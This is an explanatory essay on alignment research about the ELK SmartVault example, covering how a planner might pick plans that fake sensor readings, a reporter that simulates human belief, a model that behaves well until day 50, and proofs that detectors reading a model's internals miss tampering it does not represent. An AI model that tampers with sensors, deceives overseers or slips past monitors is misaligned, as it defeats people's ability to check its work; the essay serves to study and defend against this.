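# Tampering that a predictive model does not itself represent

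## The vault example, latent knowledge and detection by reasons

A model can correctly forecast sensor readings while being wrong about the world. For example, suppose a single camera watches a diamond in a vault. A trained model receives the camera's recent footage and a plan for operating the vault's locks and doors, and it forecasts that the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal for the next hour. During that hour, a thief takes the diamond and feeds old footage into the camera's line. Nothing in the model's input pointed to this thief, and no step of its computation represented him. The forecast still comes true because the old footage shows the diamond.

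The case matters for research on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Several alignment proposals try to catch faked readings by looking for traces of the faking inside the model, but this thief's faking left no traces there. The proposals were developed around a very similar story in which the model does take the faking into account.

### The SmartVault

That story comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that work even in the worst case. The report describes a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and of actuators that can be combined to stop even sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

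The system's core is a predictor that takes camera observations and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can watch the predicted video and judge whether the result looks good. A second model learns to imitate those judgments. The planner searches for an action sequence whose predicted video gets a good score, and the vault executes it.

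P(a) is the video that the predictor forecasts for plan a, and S is the function that scores a video. The planner looks for the plan that maximizes S(P(a)). That expression has no term for whether the diamond is still in the vault. A plan that locks the robbers out and a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens get the same score if their predicted videos look alike, so the search may return either. This can happen without any wish to deceive, provided the search is broad enough to reach tampering plans and they score as well as honest ones.

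How likely this is depends on which kind of plan is easier to find. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, warns that if tampering is easier than doing the job, people may build powerful systems that take creative actions to corrupt their measurements. He adds that patching the sensors each time someone discovers a trick can make this worse in one respect, because the resulting system may work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently complex plan might defeat them all, and an owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

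### Latent knowledge and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues propose getting the answer from the predictor instead. Suppose the planner finds an elaborate plan that ends with a fake image on the camera, and the predictor forecasts that image correctly. They argue that the predictor must then in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room.

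Latent knowledge consists of facts about the world that a model's computation tracks and uses but its output does not state. The authors offer informal criteria for "know" but no formal definition. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts honestly. If the owner could ask whether the video shows what is really happening and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked.

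Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor as working in two stages, a long computation that determines what is happening and a shorter one that turns the result into video. The reporter is an extra output attached to the long computation that produces answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, so the training examples come from easy episodes, in which a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering it attempts is obvious to the people labeling the data.

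Two different reporters would do well on those examples. A direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

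On easy episodes the translator and the simulator give identical answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When a fake is good enough to fool people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A planner that relies on the simulator therefore again chooses plans that fool people. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator.

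In current work on ELK, as in the SmartVault example, the model contains the missing fact and the difficulty is getting it out. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. They trained test models to look for vulnerabilities in code and to withhold the solution when the overseer seems not to know it.

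### Detection by reasons

Training a reporter requires labelled answers, but people cannot label answers reliably when tampering is good enough to fool them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, describes an approach that does not need these labels.

Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu explained it with the example of a widget factory. Nobody there can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures every widget and doesn't sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. With an AI system, however, a bad outcome may leave every available measurement looking normal. Xu proposes applying the same idea to the system's reasoning, of which people have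 many examples they believe to be good.

For the vault, the method starts from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in place and, as far as people can tell, really does. In these situations, the predictor consistently forecasts that the diamond will appear safe. This forecast follows a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show consistent views of it, and it keeps the same place and shape from one frame to the next. Something must explain why the predictor produces this pattern so regularly.

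Christiano wants an explanation, which he labels π, of how the predictor's weights produce the pattern when applied to the kind of inputs it receives. π refers only to those weights and inputs. It therefore excludes the explanation that training fitted the predictor to a reality in which diamonds stay where people leave them, because that concerns the predictor's history. For a simple predictor, π might mention built-in objects with stable properties. For one that resembles a physics simulation, π might describe photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In both cases, π is the normal reason for "the diamond appears safe".

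The predictor then forecasts a safe-looking diamond again on a new input, and we ask whether π accounts for this forecast too. In Christiano's example of a changed reason, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but now because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made an object that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the normal reason. Atoms ordinarily stay in their arrangement because small disturbances do not shift them, whereas here somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was.

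In the post's notation, f is the model combined with some property of its output (such as whether the diamond appears safe), and the search is for inputs that are outliers in how f handles them. These need not be the inputs that look unusual. A program that has learned to add will use the same procedure on two numbers larger than any in its training, and in Filan's interview Xu gives this as a case that should not raise an alarm. He also considers an AI that checks each day whether day 50 has arrived and behaves well as long as it has not. If training stops at day 40, the check always comes out the same way during training, and any explanation of the good behaviour has to rely on that. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation fails even though the date is just the next one in the sequence.

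Later researchers have kept the set-up but changed how they compare mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a defender receives a trained network and a trusted set, and must decide whether a new output arises from mechanisms consistent with that set or absent from it. The defender compares mechanisms using influence functions, which measure how far two examples depend on the same network parameters.

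The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own version is still an outline. It needs a precise notion of "explanation", and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The same post lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, mostly set aside for now. Christiano, who has since returned to ARC as its executive director, explains in *Returning to ARC* that this is because the bottleneck is probably finding explanations of a network's behaviour at all. There is therefore no finished detector whose failures could be listed, but we can still ask which tampering one could catch in principle, because the answer depends on what there is inside the model to explain.

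### Whether the prediction depends on the tampering

Christiano's post opens with a model that might predict either that the diamond will "actually" remain in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. In both cases, the predictor's computation includes the reason the diamond appears on camera. The same is true of the worked example in the 2021 report, where the predictor is a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. It takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given, computes probabilities for all the other variables, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. Christiano and colleagues point out that if it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper, the tampering must be reflected somewhere in those probabilities.

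The argument is sound, and it depends on the word "because". In the replayed footage case, the predictor forecasts a diamond because diamonds that nobody touches stay where they are. The forecast came true because of the thief, who played no part in the predictor's reasons for making it.

Christiano and colleagues observe that a faked scene looks normal only because someone did additional work to make it look that way. When the planner's own actions put a fake image on the camera, the predictor must compute the effect of those actions to get the video right. But the thief with the old footage works unseen and aims to reproduce the picture that an undisturbed camera would have shown, so a predictor that leaves him out loses no accuracy. The project of eliciting latent knowledge started from the inference that a predictor that forecasts the video correctly knows about the tampering, and that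 inference fails in the thief's case.

Tampering is represented if some feature of the model's computation tracks it and helps produce the prediction. It is unrepresented if no feature tracks it, so that the model computes just what it would have computed if nobody had tampered.

The predictor may or may not represent a thief's tampering, so the distinction between represented and unrepresented tampering is different from the one between tampering by the planner and tampering by outsiders. In the usual telling, according to a comment on *Some hacky ELK ideas*, some of the sensor readings have already led the predictor to expect the thief's tampering, and the problem is that the predictor picks up on signs that people would miss. Suppose footage from the evening before had shown a man splicing a recorder into the camera cable, and the predictor had used those frames in its forecast. His replay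 would then be represented tampering, even though the theft, the looped footage and the forecast of a diamond on its pedestal could all be the same as before.

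## When a model counts as knowing that a sensor was faked

To tell which fakes a model represents, we need some idea of what it means for a model to know about a fake. The ELK problem depends on the same idea. Christiano and colleagues start from an ordinary trained model and look for a modified version that runs about as fast, predicts about as well, and answers questions in natural language. The modified model succeeds if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

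A false answer can meet that condition. In one of the paper's examples, somebody secretly swaps a chair at 7:05 for a new one chosen to look identical. At 7:06, it is false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. But a model that does not represent the swap could give that answer and still meet the condition, because it has no better answer to withhold.

Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of knowledge until somebody solves the problem, and until then they rely on human judgment to decide whether a model knows something. This rarely causes difficulty in their method, in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a model on which it would fail. So far the breaker has always found failures in which the model clearly knew. For example, the predictor works out that the diamond is in a robber's pack, but the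 reporter says it is on the pedestal. They would count it as progress if people had to argue about whether a model "really" knew. The example of the thief with the old footage raises that argument early, because it is unclear whether the predictor contains anything to report.

### The informal criteria

Suppose a model M receives an input x and a question Q, and answers A when a different answer, A′, is right. The paper lists some features that together strongly suggest that M knew A′ was better.

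Several of the criteria concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world, called Z. The answers A and A′ must be very different, and Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words. "Is the diamond in the vault?" easily meets these criteria if the model is good with language.

The other criteria concern the loss, which is the number that training reduces. A predictor's loss measures how badly its forecast fits the video that then arrives. Z has to matter to the loss, meaning that the best forecast would be different if Z were different. Two further criteria decide the thief's case.

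- The feature criterion: some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and that correlation is causally responsible for the model achieving a lower loss.
- The loss criterion: on this particular input, the model's output gets a significantly lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where A is the better answer. The same feature has to be what makes the difference.

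The causal part of the feature criterion rules out correlations that do not help lower the loss. Suppose a predictor tracks temperature because warm cameras produce grainier pictures, and suppose thieves prefer warm nights. The temperature feature then correlates with theft, but it lowers the loss by improving predictions of the grain, so it does not amount to knowledge of thefts. The loss criterion adds a check on the case at hand, because a feature that tracks the diamond correctly on a thousand nights can still be wrong tonight.

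Both criteria fit the kind of tampering the SmartVault's planner might choose. Suppose a plan lets a robber reach the pedestal but first slides a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on camera. Let Q be "Is the camera showing the room?" The predictor has a variable that represents the photograph, and its forecast is right because of that variable. Without the photograph, the camera would have shown the robber, and a forecast of a diamond would have been badly wrong.

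Christiano and colleagues do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions for knowledge, so when a criterion fails, we still have to look at why before concluding that the model is ignorant. They can also imagine a case that meets every criterion in which the model intuitively didn't know, so the criteria are not strictly sufficient either.

### From accurate prediction to knowledge

The argument that a good predictor must know about tampering takes only a sentence or two in the original. It is easier to examine with its steps written out:

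1. The predictor forecasts the video correctly.
2. During the period of the forecast the camera stops showing the room, so what it shows depends on the tampering.
3. A predictor that left the tampering out would have forecast a different video.
4. Therefore the predictor did not leave the tampering out, and something in its computation reflects it.

Christiano and colleagues go straight from step 2 to the conclusion without stating step 3. The argument needs step 3, and the conclusion follows once it is added.

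In the SmartVault, step 3 is usually true. If a plan leaves the diamond unprotected, a robber will be in the room, and a predictor that modelled only the room would forecast a robber. Always forecasting a diamond wouldn't work either, because the predictor receives many different plans and would be wrong about all those that end with an empty pedestal in plain view.

With the thief, steps 1 and 2 are still true but step 3 is false, because his footage shows the same undisturbed room that the predictor forecasts without him. The thief doesn't need to know that the predictor exists, since he may only be trying to fool a guard who watches the screen.

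The 2021 report itself comes close to this problem when it considers letting a trusted person operate the SmartVault. The operator tries to fool other people who are watching and then labels the episode, which yields correct labels for tampering that the watchers would miss. Christiano and colleagues concede that the operator may sometimes think of something that fools even the AI, in which case an honest reporter would also answer wrongly. In a footnote, however, they consider an operator who hacks the camera. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecast that everything would look fine on video, it must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used. (They add that the argument has subtleties they are skipping.)

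These two remarks are consistent only if a predictor that misses the hack also gets the video wrong. It will if the video would have shown the effects of the operator's actions without the hack, such as the vault door opening, but not if the predictor treats the actions as harmless and the hack displays the same quiet room it forecast. Step 3 can therefore fail without a third party, though a third party makes the failure easy to arrange because his actions are not among the predictor's inputs.

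*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan with the same structure. The plan tampers with every sensor in a way the sensors cannot detect, and feeds them whatever they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. The post calls this "going into the matrix". Afterwards, anything may happen to the diamond as long as the false feed stays on. A direct translator should answer "no" if somebody then steals the diamond and "yes" if nobody does.

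But the readings are the same either way, so a predictor can forecast them perfectly without representing which of the two happened. It may represent the feed as false and have no information about the diamond. It could even fail to represent the tampering, since a predictor that wrongly treated the whole plan as having no effect would forecast the right readings.

### The same loss with and without the theft

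To see how the loss criterion treats the thief, suppose the camera gives a single reading for the hour, either "diamond" or "empty pedestal". The predictor gives a probability of 0.99 to the diamond staying safe and treats the camera as faithful, so it also gives 0.99 to the reading "diamond" and 0.01 to "empty pedestal". Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual reading.

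| What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | Camera reading | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody comes | Yes | Diamond | −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 |
| A thief takes the diamond and replays old footage | No | Diamond | −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone | No | Empty pedestal | −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.605 |

On the night of the replay, the right answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is "no". The loss criterion compares the loss on that night with the loss on a night when "yes" would have been right, such as the night when nobody comes. It requires the loss on the replay night to be significantly lower, but both losses are 0.010, so the criterion is not met.

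For the question "Is the camera showing the room?" the result depends on what the replay is compared with. If the alternative is that the thief stays at home, the losses are again equal. If the alternative is that he steals the diamond and doesn't touch the camera, the actual loss is lower by about 4.6. The paper's phrase "some kind of counterfactual" allows either reading. The predictor fails the criterion on both, because the criterion also requires that the low loss come from a feature that tracks the tampering. This predictor has no such feature, and its loss was low because of the thief's footage.

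The predictor does have a feature that correlates with the diamond's real position on ordinary nights and makes the forecasts good, so the feature criterion is satisfied for the diamond. Tonight the predictor still represents the diamond's state, but incorrectly, because it assigns a 99% probability to the diamond being safe when it is not.

Training on the episode will not correct the mistake. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each of the model's weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The adjustment depends on the current weights, the input and the video the model received. These are all the same on the quiet night and the night of the replay, so the adjustment is the same too.

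We can also work out the direction of the training update. Suppose the predictor computes a score s and converts it into the probability of the reading "diamond" by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). When the camera shows a diamond, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is p − 1, which is −0.01 here. The training step therefore raises s slightly, so after the theft the model is a little more confident that diamonds stay where they are. When the camera shows an empty pedestal, the derivative is p, or 0.99, so the training step lowers s, and the gradient is 99 times as large.

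More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the camera shows the diamond on 990 of 1,000 nights and an empty pedestal on the other 10, with nothing in the inputs to tell the nights apart. The best constant forecast is 0.99, with a total loss of about 56. If replayed footage hid a theft on k of the 990 nights that showed the diamond, the loss doesn't depend on k. When k is 0, the diamond was safe on 99% of nights, and the model is right about the vault as well as the camera. When k is 90, the diamond was safe on only 90% of nights, so the model's confidence in the diamond is far too high, even though its forecasts of the camera are still perfectly calibrated.

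A more capable model with the same inputs could not avoid this. On a replay night, representing the thief could at most raise the model's forecast from 0.99 to 1, which would reduce its loss by 0.010. But if nothing in the input distinguishes that night from the others, a model can get this reduction only by becoming more confident every night, and the added loss on the ten nights when the pedestal is visibly empty would outweigh it.

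The third row of the table is an ordinary mistake. The predictor was wrong about the diamond, the camera showed the error, and the large loss produces a large correction. Christiano relies on this kind of correction in a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, replying to Ramana Kumar, who doubted that the method would always catch a missing diamond. Christiano wrote that if the new video fails to show a stable diamond, the model is making a mistake, and he is much less worried about that because people can train on the new data. Fixing such mistakes also doesn't put careful developers at a disadvantage against reckless ones.

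That remedy works when the mistake shows up in the sensor data. When a thief replays footage, the predictor is wrong about the vault, but the new data look like another success.

### Equal loss when the model does know

Equal losses with and without tampering do not prove that a model is ignorant of the tampering. The predictor that had seen a man splicing a recorder into the camera cable has a variable for replayed footage, sets it to "yes", and therefore forecasts a diamond on camera. If it gives that outcome a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.010. If the man had never come, it would have forecast a diamond in the usual way, and its loss would again have been about 0.010.

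The loss criterion also fails for this predictor on the question about the diamond, although most people would say the predictor knows the diamond is gone. A score computed from the later readings doesn't show whether the predictor used the earlier ones. This is a good reason not to treat the criteria as necessary conditions.

The two predictors reach the forecast differently, because only the informed one has a feature for replays. On other nights this feature lowers its loss, for example by helping it predict the visible jump when a loop of footage restarts, and tonight the feature helped produce the forecast. In principle we could check this by intervening on the computation. If we set the replay feature to "no" and leave the expected theft in place, the informed predictor should switch to forecasting an empty pedestal.

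In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano later suggested a test based on explanations instead of losses. Kumar had argued there that the whole approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its forecasts still applies. Kumar thought these two requirements contradict each other, which would make the approach a definition of "knows".

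Christiano called the claim fuzzy and philosophical but not empty. Roughly, he holds that a model doesn't know that something weird is happening on an input if every small heuristic argument that explains its behaviour on the training set also applies to that input. A heuristic argument explains what a network does without proving it. People can look for cases where a model intuitively seems to know about a distinction that no such argument captures. He added that the notion of knowing is only an intermediate step, and that he ultimately cares about whether a model could pursue a complex plan to tamper with the sensors without any of these arguments revealing the difference.

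His test distinguishes the two predictors, which the loss criterion did not. The uninformed predictor forecasts a diamond tonight in the same way as on every quiet night, so whatever explains its forecasts on those nights also explains this one, and under the test it doesn't know that the sensor was faked. For the informed predictor, an explanation based on the diamond being undisturbed covers the quiet nights but not tonight's forecast, so it does not count as ignorant. The test is less settled than a comparison of losses because nobody has yet defined precisely what a heuristic argument is. That matters little in the thief's case, since by stipulation nothing about him enters the uninformed predictor's computation.

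Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinks it is running, and happens to look when its hands show the right time. The man's belief about the time is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the clock would have shown the same time whenever he looked. Similarly, the uninformed predictor forecasts the camera reading correctly, but for reasons unrelated to what makes the forecast true.

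The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The man has one true belief, whereas the predictor has a true belief about the camera and a false one about the diamond. The man will also discover his error if he looks again ten minutes later, but another look at the camera won't expose the theft, because the thief can keep the footage running for as long as he likes.

### Before and after the new video

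A predictor that knows nothing of a fake when it makes its forecast may still recognise the fake once the new video arrives. Christiano and colleagues make room for this in an appendix that describes the predictor more precisely. They use a variational autoencoder, a type of model that summarises each episode in a list of numbers z, its latent state. Write b for the footage so far, a for the planned actions and v for the new video. The model has three learned parts:

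- p(z | b, a) is a probability distribution over latent states before the new video. It describes what the model expects to happen.
- q(z | b, a, v) is a distribution over the same states once the model has the new video. It describes what the model thinks did happen.
- p(v | z) turns a latent state into a forecast of the video.

Training minimises the standard loss for such models:

loss = KL( q(z | b, a, v) ‖ p(z | b, a) ) − E_q[ ln p(v | z) ]

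The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has to revise its view of the episode when the video comes in. The second term is large if the revised view describes the video badly. (The authors' pseudocode draws z from the earlier distribution when it computes the second term, but the standard bound that they name uses the later one.)

During training, the reporter reads states z drawn from q, which uses the whole episode, because the people grading its answers have watched the whole episode too. A planner needs the reporter's answers before the vault does anything, when only the state from p(z | b, a) is available. Whether the model counts as knowing about a fake can therefore depend on whether the reporter reads the state predicted before the episode or the one inferred afterward.

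For a perfect replay, the two answers are the same. The footage so far, the planned actions and the new video are exactly what they would have been on a quiet night. Since q depends on nothing else, it gives the same distribution over latent states as on the quiet night. The model therefore represents no more about the theft afterwards than it did before, and the theft again has no effect on the loss.

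An imperfect fake is different. In another part of their report, Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips after he has gone. Suppose that before the episode the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to someone putting up such a screen, which already amounts to a vague, general anticipation of tampering. Suppose also that half of these screens rip within the hour, and that something which looks just like a rip appears on only one in a million ordinary nights. When the rip appears, Bayes' rule gives

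P(screen | rip) = (0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.98.

The rip takes the predictor from near certainty that there is no screen to near certainty that there is one. The loss includes the divergence between the earlier and later distributions, which is about 8.9 for this one variable, so training now strongly favors detecting earlier signs of a screen. If the screen never rips and reproduces the quiet room so well that the video is equally likely with or without it, the probability of a screen stays at 1 in 10,000 and the divergence is zero.

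This calculation assumes that the model can represent a fake screen. A predictor that can't might treat the rip as a fault in the lens. Its loss would still rise, because it had given that picture almost no probability, and after enough ripped screens training might well produce a variable for fake screens. A flawless fake causes no such rise in loss, so it doesn't train the model to represent fakes. The tampering that a predictor learns about from its own sensor data will therefore tend to be badly done or preceded by some warning.

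Recognizing the tampering in hindsight comes too late to reject the plan that has just run. It can still improve the next forecast, because the predictor's input now includes the video of the rip. A predictor that did not represent the screen at nine o'clock may represent it at ten and take it into account in later forecasts. An honest reporter would therefore answer "the diamond is safe" from the nine o'clock forecast and "the diamond is probably gone" an hour later. The information that changed the answer was not in the model at nine, so the change does not show that the reporter was hiding something.

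## Why a detector that reads the model's internals misses such tampering

A detector that inspects the predictor at nine o'clock, before the screen rips, has only the predictor's computation to go on, just as an honest reporter does. If a theft leaves that computation exactly as it would have been on a quiet night, anything we could work out from it also stays the same. A short proof makes this argument precise and shows what it assumes.

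### Equal alarm rates

Let x be the predictor's entire input on a given night, namely the footage so far and the planned actions. Let c be its whole computation on x, including every intermediate value. Let T be 1 if somebody tampers with the sensors in the coming hour and 0 otherwise. Let D be 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. The detector may process c in any way, including with its own randomness.

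The proof needs two assumptions:

- Once x is fixed, tampering makes no further difference to c or D. This holds as long as the thief leaves the computers that run the predictor and the detector alone.
- T is independent of x, which means that every possible input is as likely on a night with tampering as on a night without it.

Then

P(D = 1 | T = 1) = Σₓ P(x | T = 1) · P(D = 1 | x) = Σₓ P(x | T = 0) · P(D = 1 | x) = P(D = 1 | T = 0).

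The first and last steps average the alarm rate over the possible inputs. That rate depends only on x by the first assumption, so we can write it as P(D = 1 | x) with or without tampering. The middle step replaces one input distribution with the other, and the two are equal by the second assumption.

The result holds however the detector works, whether it relies on a statistical test on the network's activations, the explanations that ARC hopes to find, or a person who understands every weight.

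Suppose a thief tampers on 10 of 1,000 nights and the detector flags 5% of all nights. It flags tampered and untouched nights at the same rate, so on average it catches 0.5 of the 10 thefts and raises 49.5 false alarms. A flagged night has a 1% chance of involving a theft, the same as a night picked at random. Making the detector more sensitive doesn't improve these odds. To catch five of the thefts on average, it would have to flag half of all nights, and 495 of its 500 alarms would be false.

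A detector that runs after the hour ends, when x includes the new video, also has the same alarm rate on perfect replays as on the quiet nights when the camera showed the diamond.

### Inputs that carry a little information

Real thieves choose which nights to steal, so T will seldom be exactly independent of x. Suppose half of the ten thefts happen on Saturdays and the footage carries a date. About 143 of the 1,000 nights are Saturdays. A detector that flags every Saturday catches 5 thefts and raises 138 false alarms, so a flagged night has a 3.5% chance of being a theft, compared with 1% for all nights. The date indicates a higher risk of theft but contains no trace of one. A detector that looks for unusual reasons wouldn't flag these nights, because the predictor processes Saturdays like any other day.

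Two inequalities limit what a detector can gain from weak cues like this. The first is

I(T; D) ≤ I(T; c) ≤ I(T; x).

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When thefts happen on 1% of nights, the uncertainty about T is 0.081 bits per night. Learning whether it is Saturday reduces it by about 0.005 bits. If the day is the only thing in x that gives information about T, no analysis of the predictor's computation can reduce it by more.

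Processing a signal cannot add information to it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this general rule to the language model BERT, whose internal representations researchers had searched for grammar. The paper proves that these representations cannot provide more information about a word's grammatical properties than the original sentence does.

The second inequality limits the alarm rates directly:

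P(D = 1 | T = 1) − P(D = 1 | T = 0) ≤ TV(c) ≤ TV(x).

The left side is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. TV(c) is the total variation distance between the distributions of c with and without tampering, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. One such event is that the computation sets off the alarm, so the difference in alarm rates cannot exceed TV(c). TV(x) is the same distance for the inputs. The Saturday detector has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.14, a difference of 0.36. If only the day matters, the total variation distance is also 0.36, so no detector could have a larger gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

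This bound is well known in work on telling two sources apart. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews how it applies to software that tries to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, where every detector gets worse as the two kinds of text become more alike. The paper also cites a result that a detector pooling independent samples needs on the order of 1/δ² of them to be reliable, where δ is the distance. A distance of 0.01 therefore requires roughly 10,000 samples, and no number of samples is enough if the distance is zero.

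The best detector reaches this limit exactly. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper about finding hidden patterns in random networks, starts from the classical result that the smallest possible sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the total variation distance. Random guessing gives a sum of 1.

Control engineers use these terms to define stealthy attacks, in which an attacker feeds false measurements to a machine. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) calls an attack "strictly stealthy" if no detector can get that sum below 1, and ε-stealthy if none can get it below 1 − ε. The thief with the old footage is strictly stealthy against any detector that reads only the predictor, but someone with other evidence, such as a guard in the corridor, may still catch him easily.

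### Cues that the prediction ignores

The bounds apply to whatever the input x contains, so how well a detector can work depends on whether x contains a cue to the tampering and on what the predictor does with that cue. If the evening's footage shows no trace of the thief and his timing follows no pattern, there is no cue, and the equal alarm rates apply in full.

Suppose a corner of the thief's recorder is visible beside the camera cable in the last few frames. The predictor may receive these pixels without using them in its forecast. Training does little to make it use them, because the replay will show what it would have forecast anyway. If the predictor doesn't use them, painting over the recorder would not change the video it outputs. An explanation of that output then need not include the recorder, and a check on whether the normal explanation still applies will pass.

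A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, might still detect the recorder. Some part of the network may carry the recorder's image even if nothing later depends on it, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows that a network keeps all the information in its input if it maps different inputs to different internal states. A person or a separate program might also find the recorder by looking at the original frames, which contain at least as much information as the activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of recorders beside cables, and people can't supply those for a trick they have never thought of.

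Something similar happens with much simpler systems. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games and compiling daily reports in AppWorld, a suite of interfaces that let programs use applications. In some formats, the agents also had to write checks that would raise an alarm if the program's assumptions stopped holding. The researchers then changed the environment so that programs failed. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks missed at least half of the failures.

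Most of the evidence of the failures was in execution records that the checks never examined. When the researchers added checks on 32 more relations in those records, most of the misses disappeared, even if they chose the relations at random. After they told the agent Codex that only a broken check would call it back, its misses with new programs fell from 69% to 6% in the game Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

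In a small example of the limit from the same study, a general-purpose monitor that learned the normal range of recorded statistics missed 61% of the failures in AppWorld, because the changes affected formats, identities and nested structures that it did not record. The tests involved no adversary, and the checks inspected a program's records instead of a neural network. But the result shows why it matters whether a cue is unread or absent, because reading more of the input can fix the problem only if the input contains a cue.

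A predictor can also use a cue for some other purpose. If thieves prefer warm nights, the temperature feature that the earlier predictor used to forecast grainy pictures also carries some information about theft. But an explanation of that predictor's forecasts would connect temperature only to grain, and it would apply equally on warm nights with and without a theft. Somebody could use the feature as a warning only if they knew from another source that thefts are more common on warm nights.

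Mechanistic anomaly detection targets predictors that use a cue as evidence of tampering. For example, when the input shows a man splicing a recorder into the cable, such a predictor predicts a replay. The internal reason for that prediction differs from the reason for its prediction on a quiet night, and a good enough method could find the difference.

"Good enough" may still be a demanding condition. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano compares the problem with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who had only this test and searched for a prime with some rare extra property might find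 a Carmichael number instead. Christiano imagines a predictor that is similarly unable to tell real smiling people from tampered sensors, and says that in some sense it "doesn't know" which it is predicting.

The Fermat test is limited by computation, since n itself determines whether n is prime, and mathematicians eventually found fast tests that Carmichael numbers don't fool. With the thief, the information is missing, and unlimited computing power wouldn't supply it. Christiano put the chance at perhaps 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. Even if such a version is true, it cannot help with a thief the predictor leaves out, because the predictor then uses the same mechanism on both kinds of night.

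### Leaving out the rare reasons

An appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection sketches an algorithm for deciding whether a forecast has a normal reason. We can apply it to the example of the thief.

The algorithm allows for a messy predictor that has many reasons to forecast a safe-looking diamond, including some that involve tampering. Even if nobody tampered in any training example, tampering may have had some probability in those situations, so the best explanation of the predictor's behaviour would include it. Nobody knows which reasons involve tampering, but if people prepare the training examples carefully, they may be confident that those reasons together account for less than some small fraction ε of the forecasts.

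In the simplest version the reasons don't overlap, and reason k produces a safe-looking forecast with probability pₖ. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the total p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.
2. On a new input with a safe-looking forecast, work out how much of the forecast each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the smallest of these amounts. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the forecast, treat the forecast as suspicious.

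This test is deliberately cautious, since a forecast passes only if it would still have an explanation after we discarded any set of reasons rare enough to be bad.

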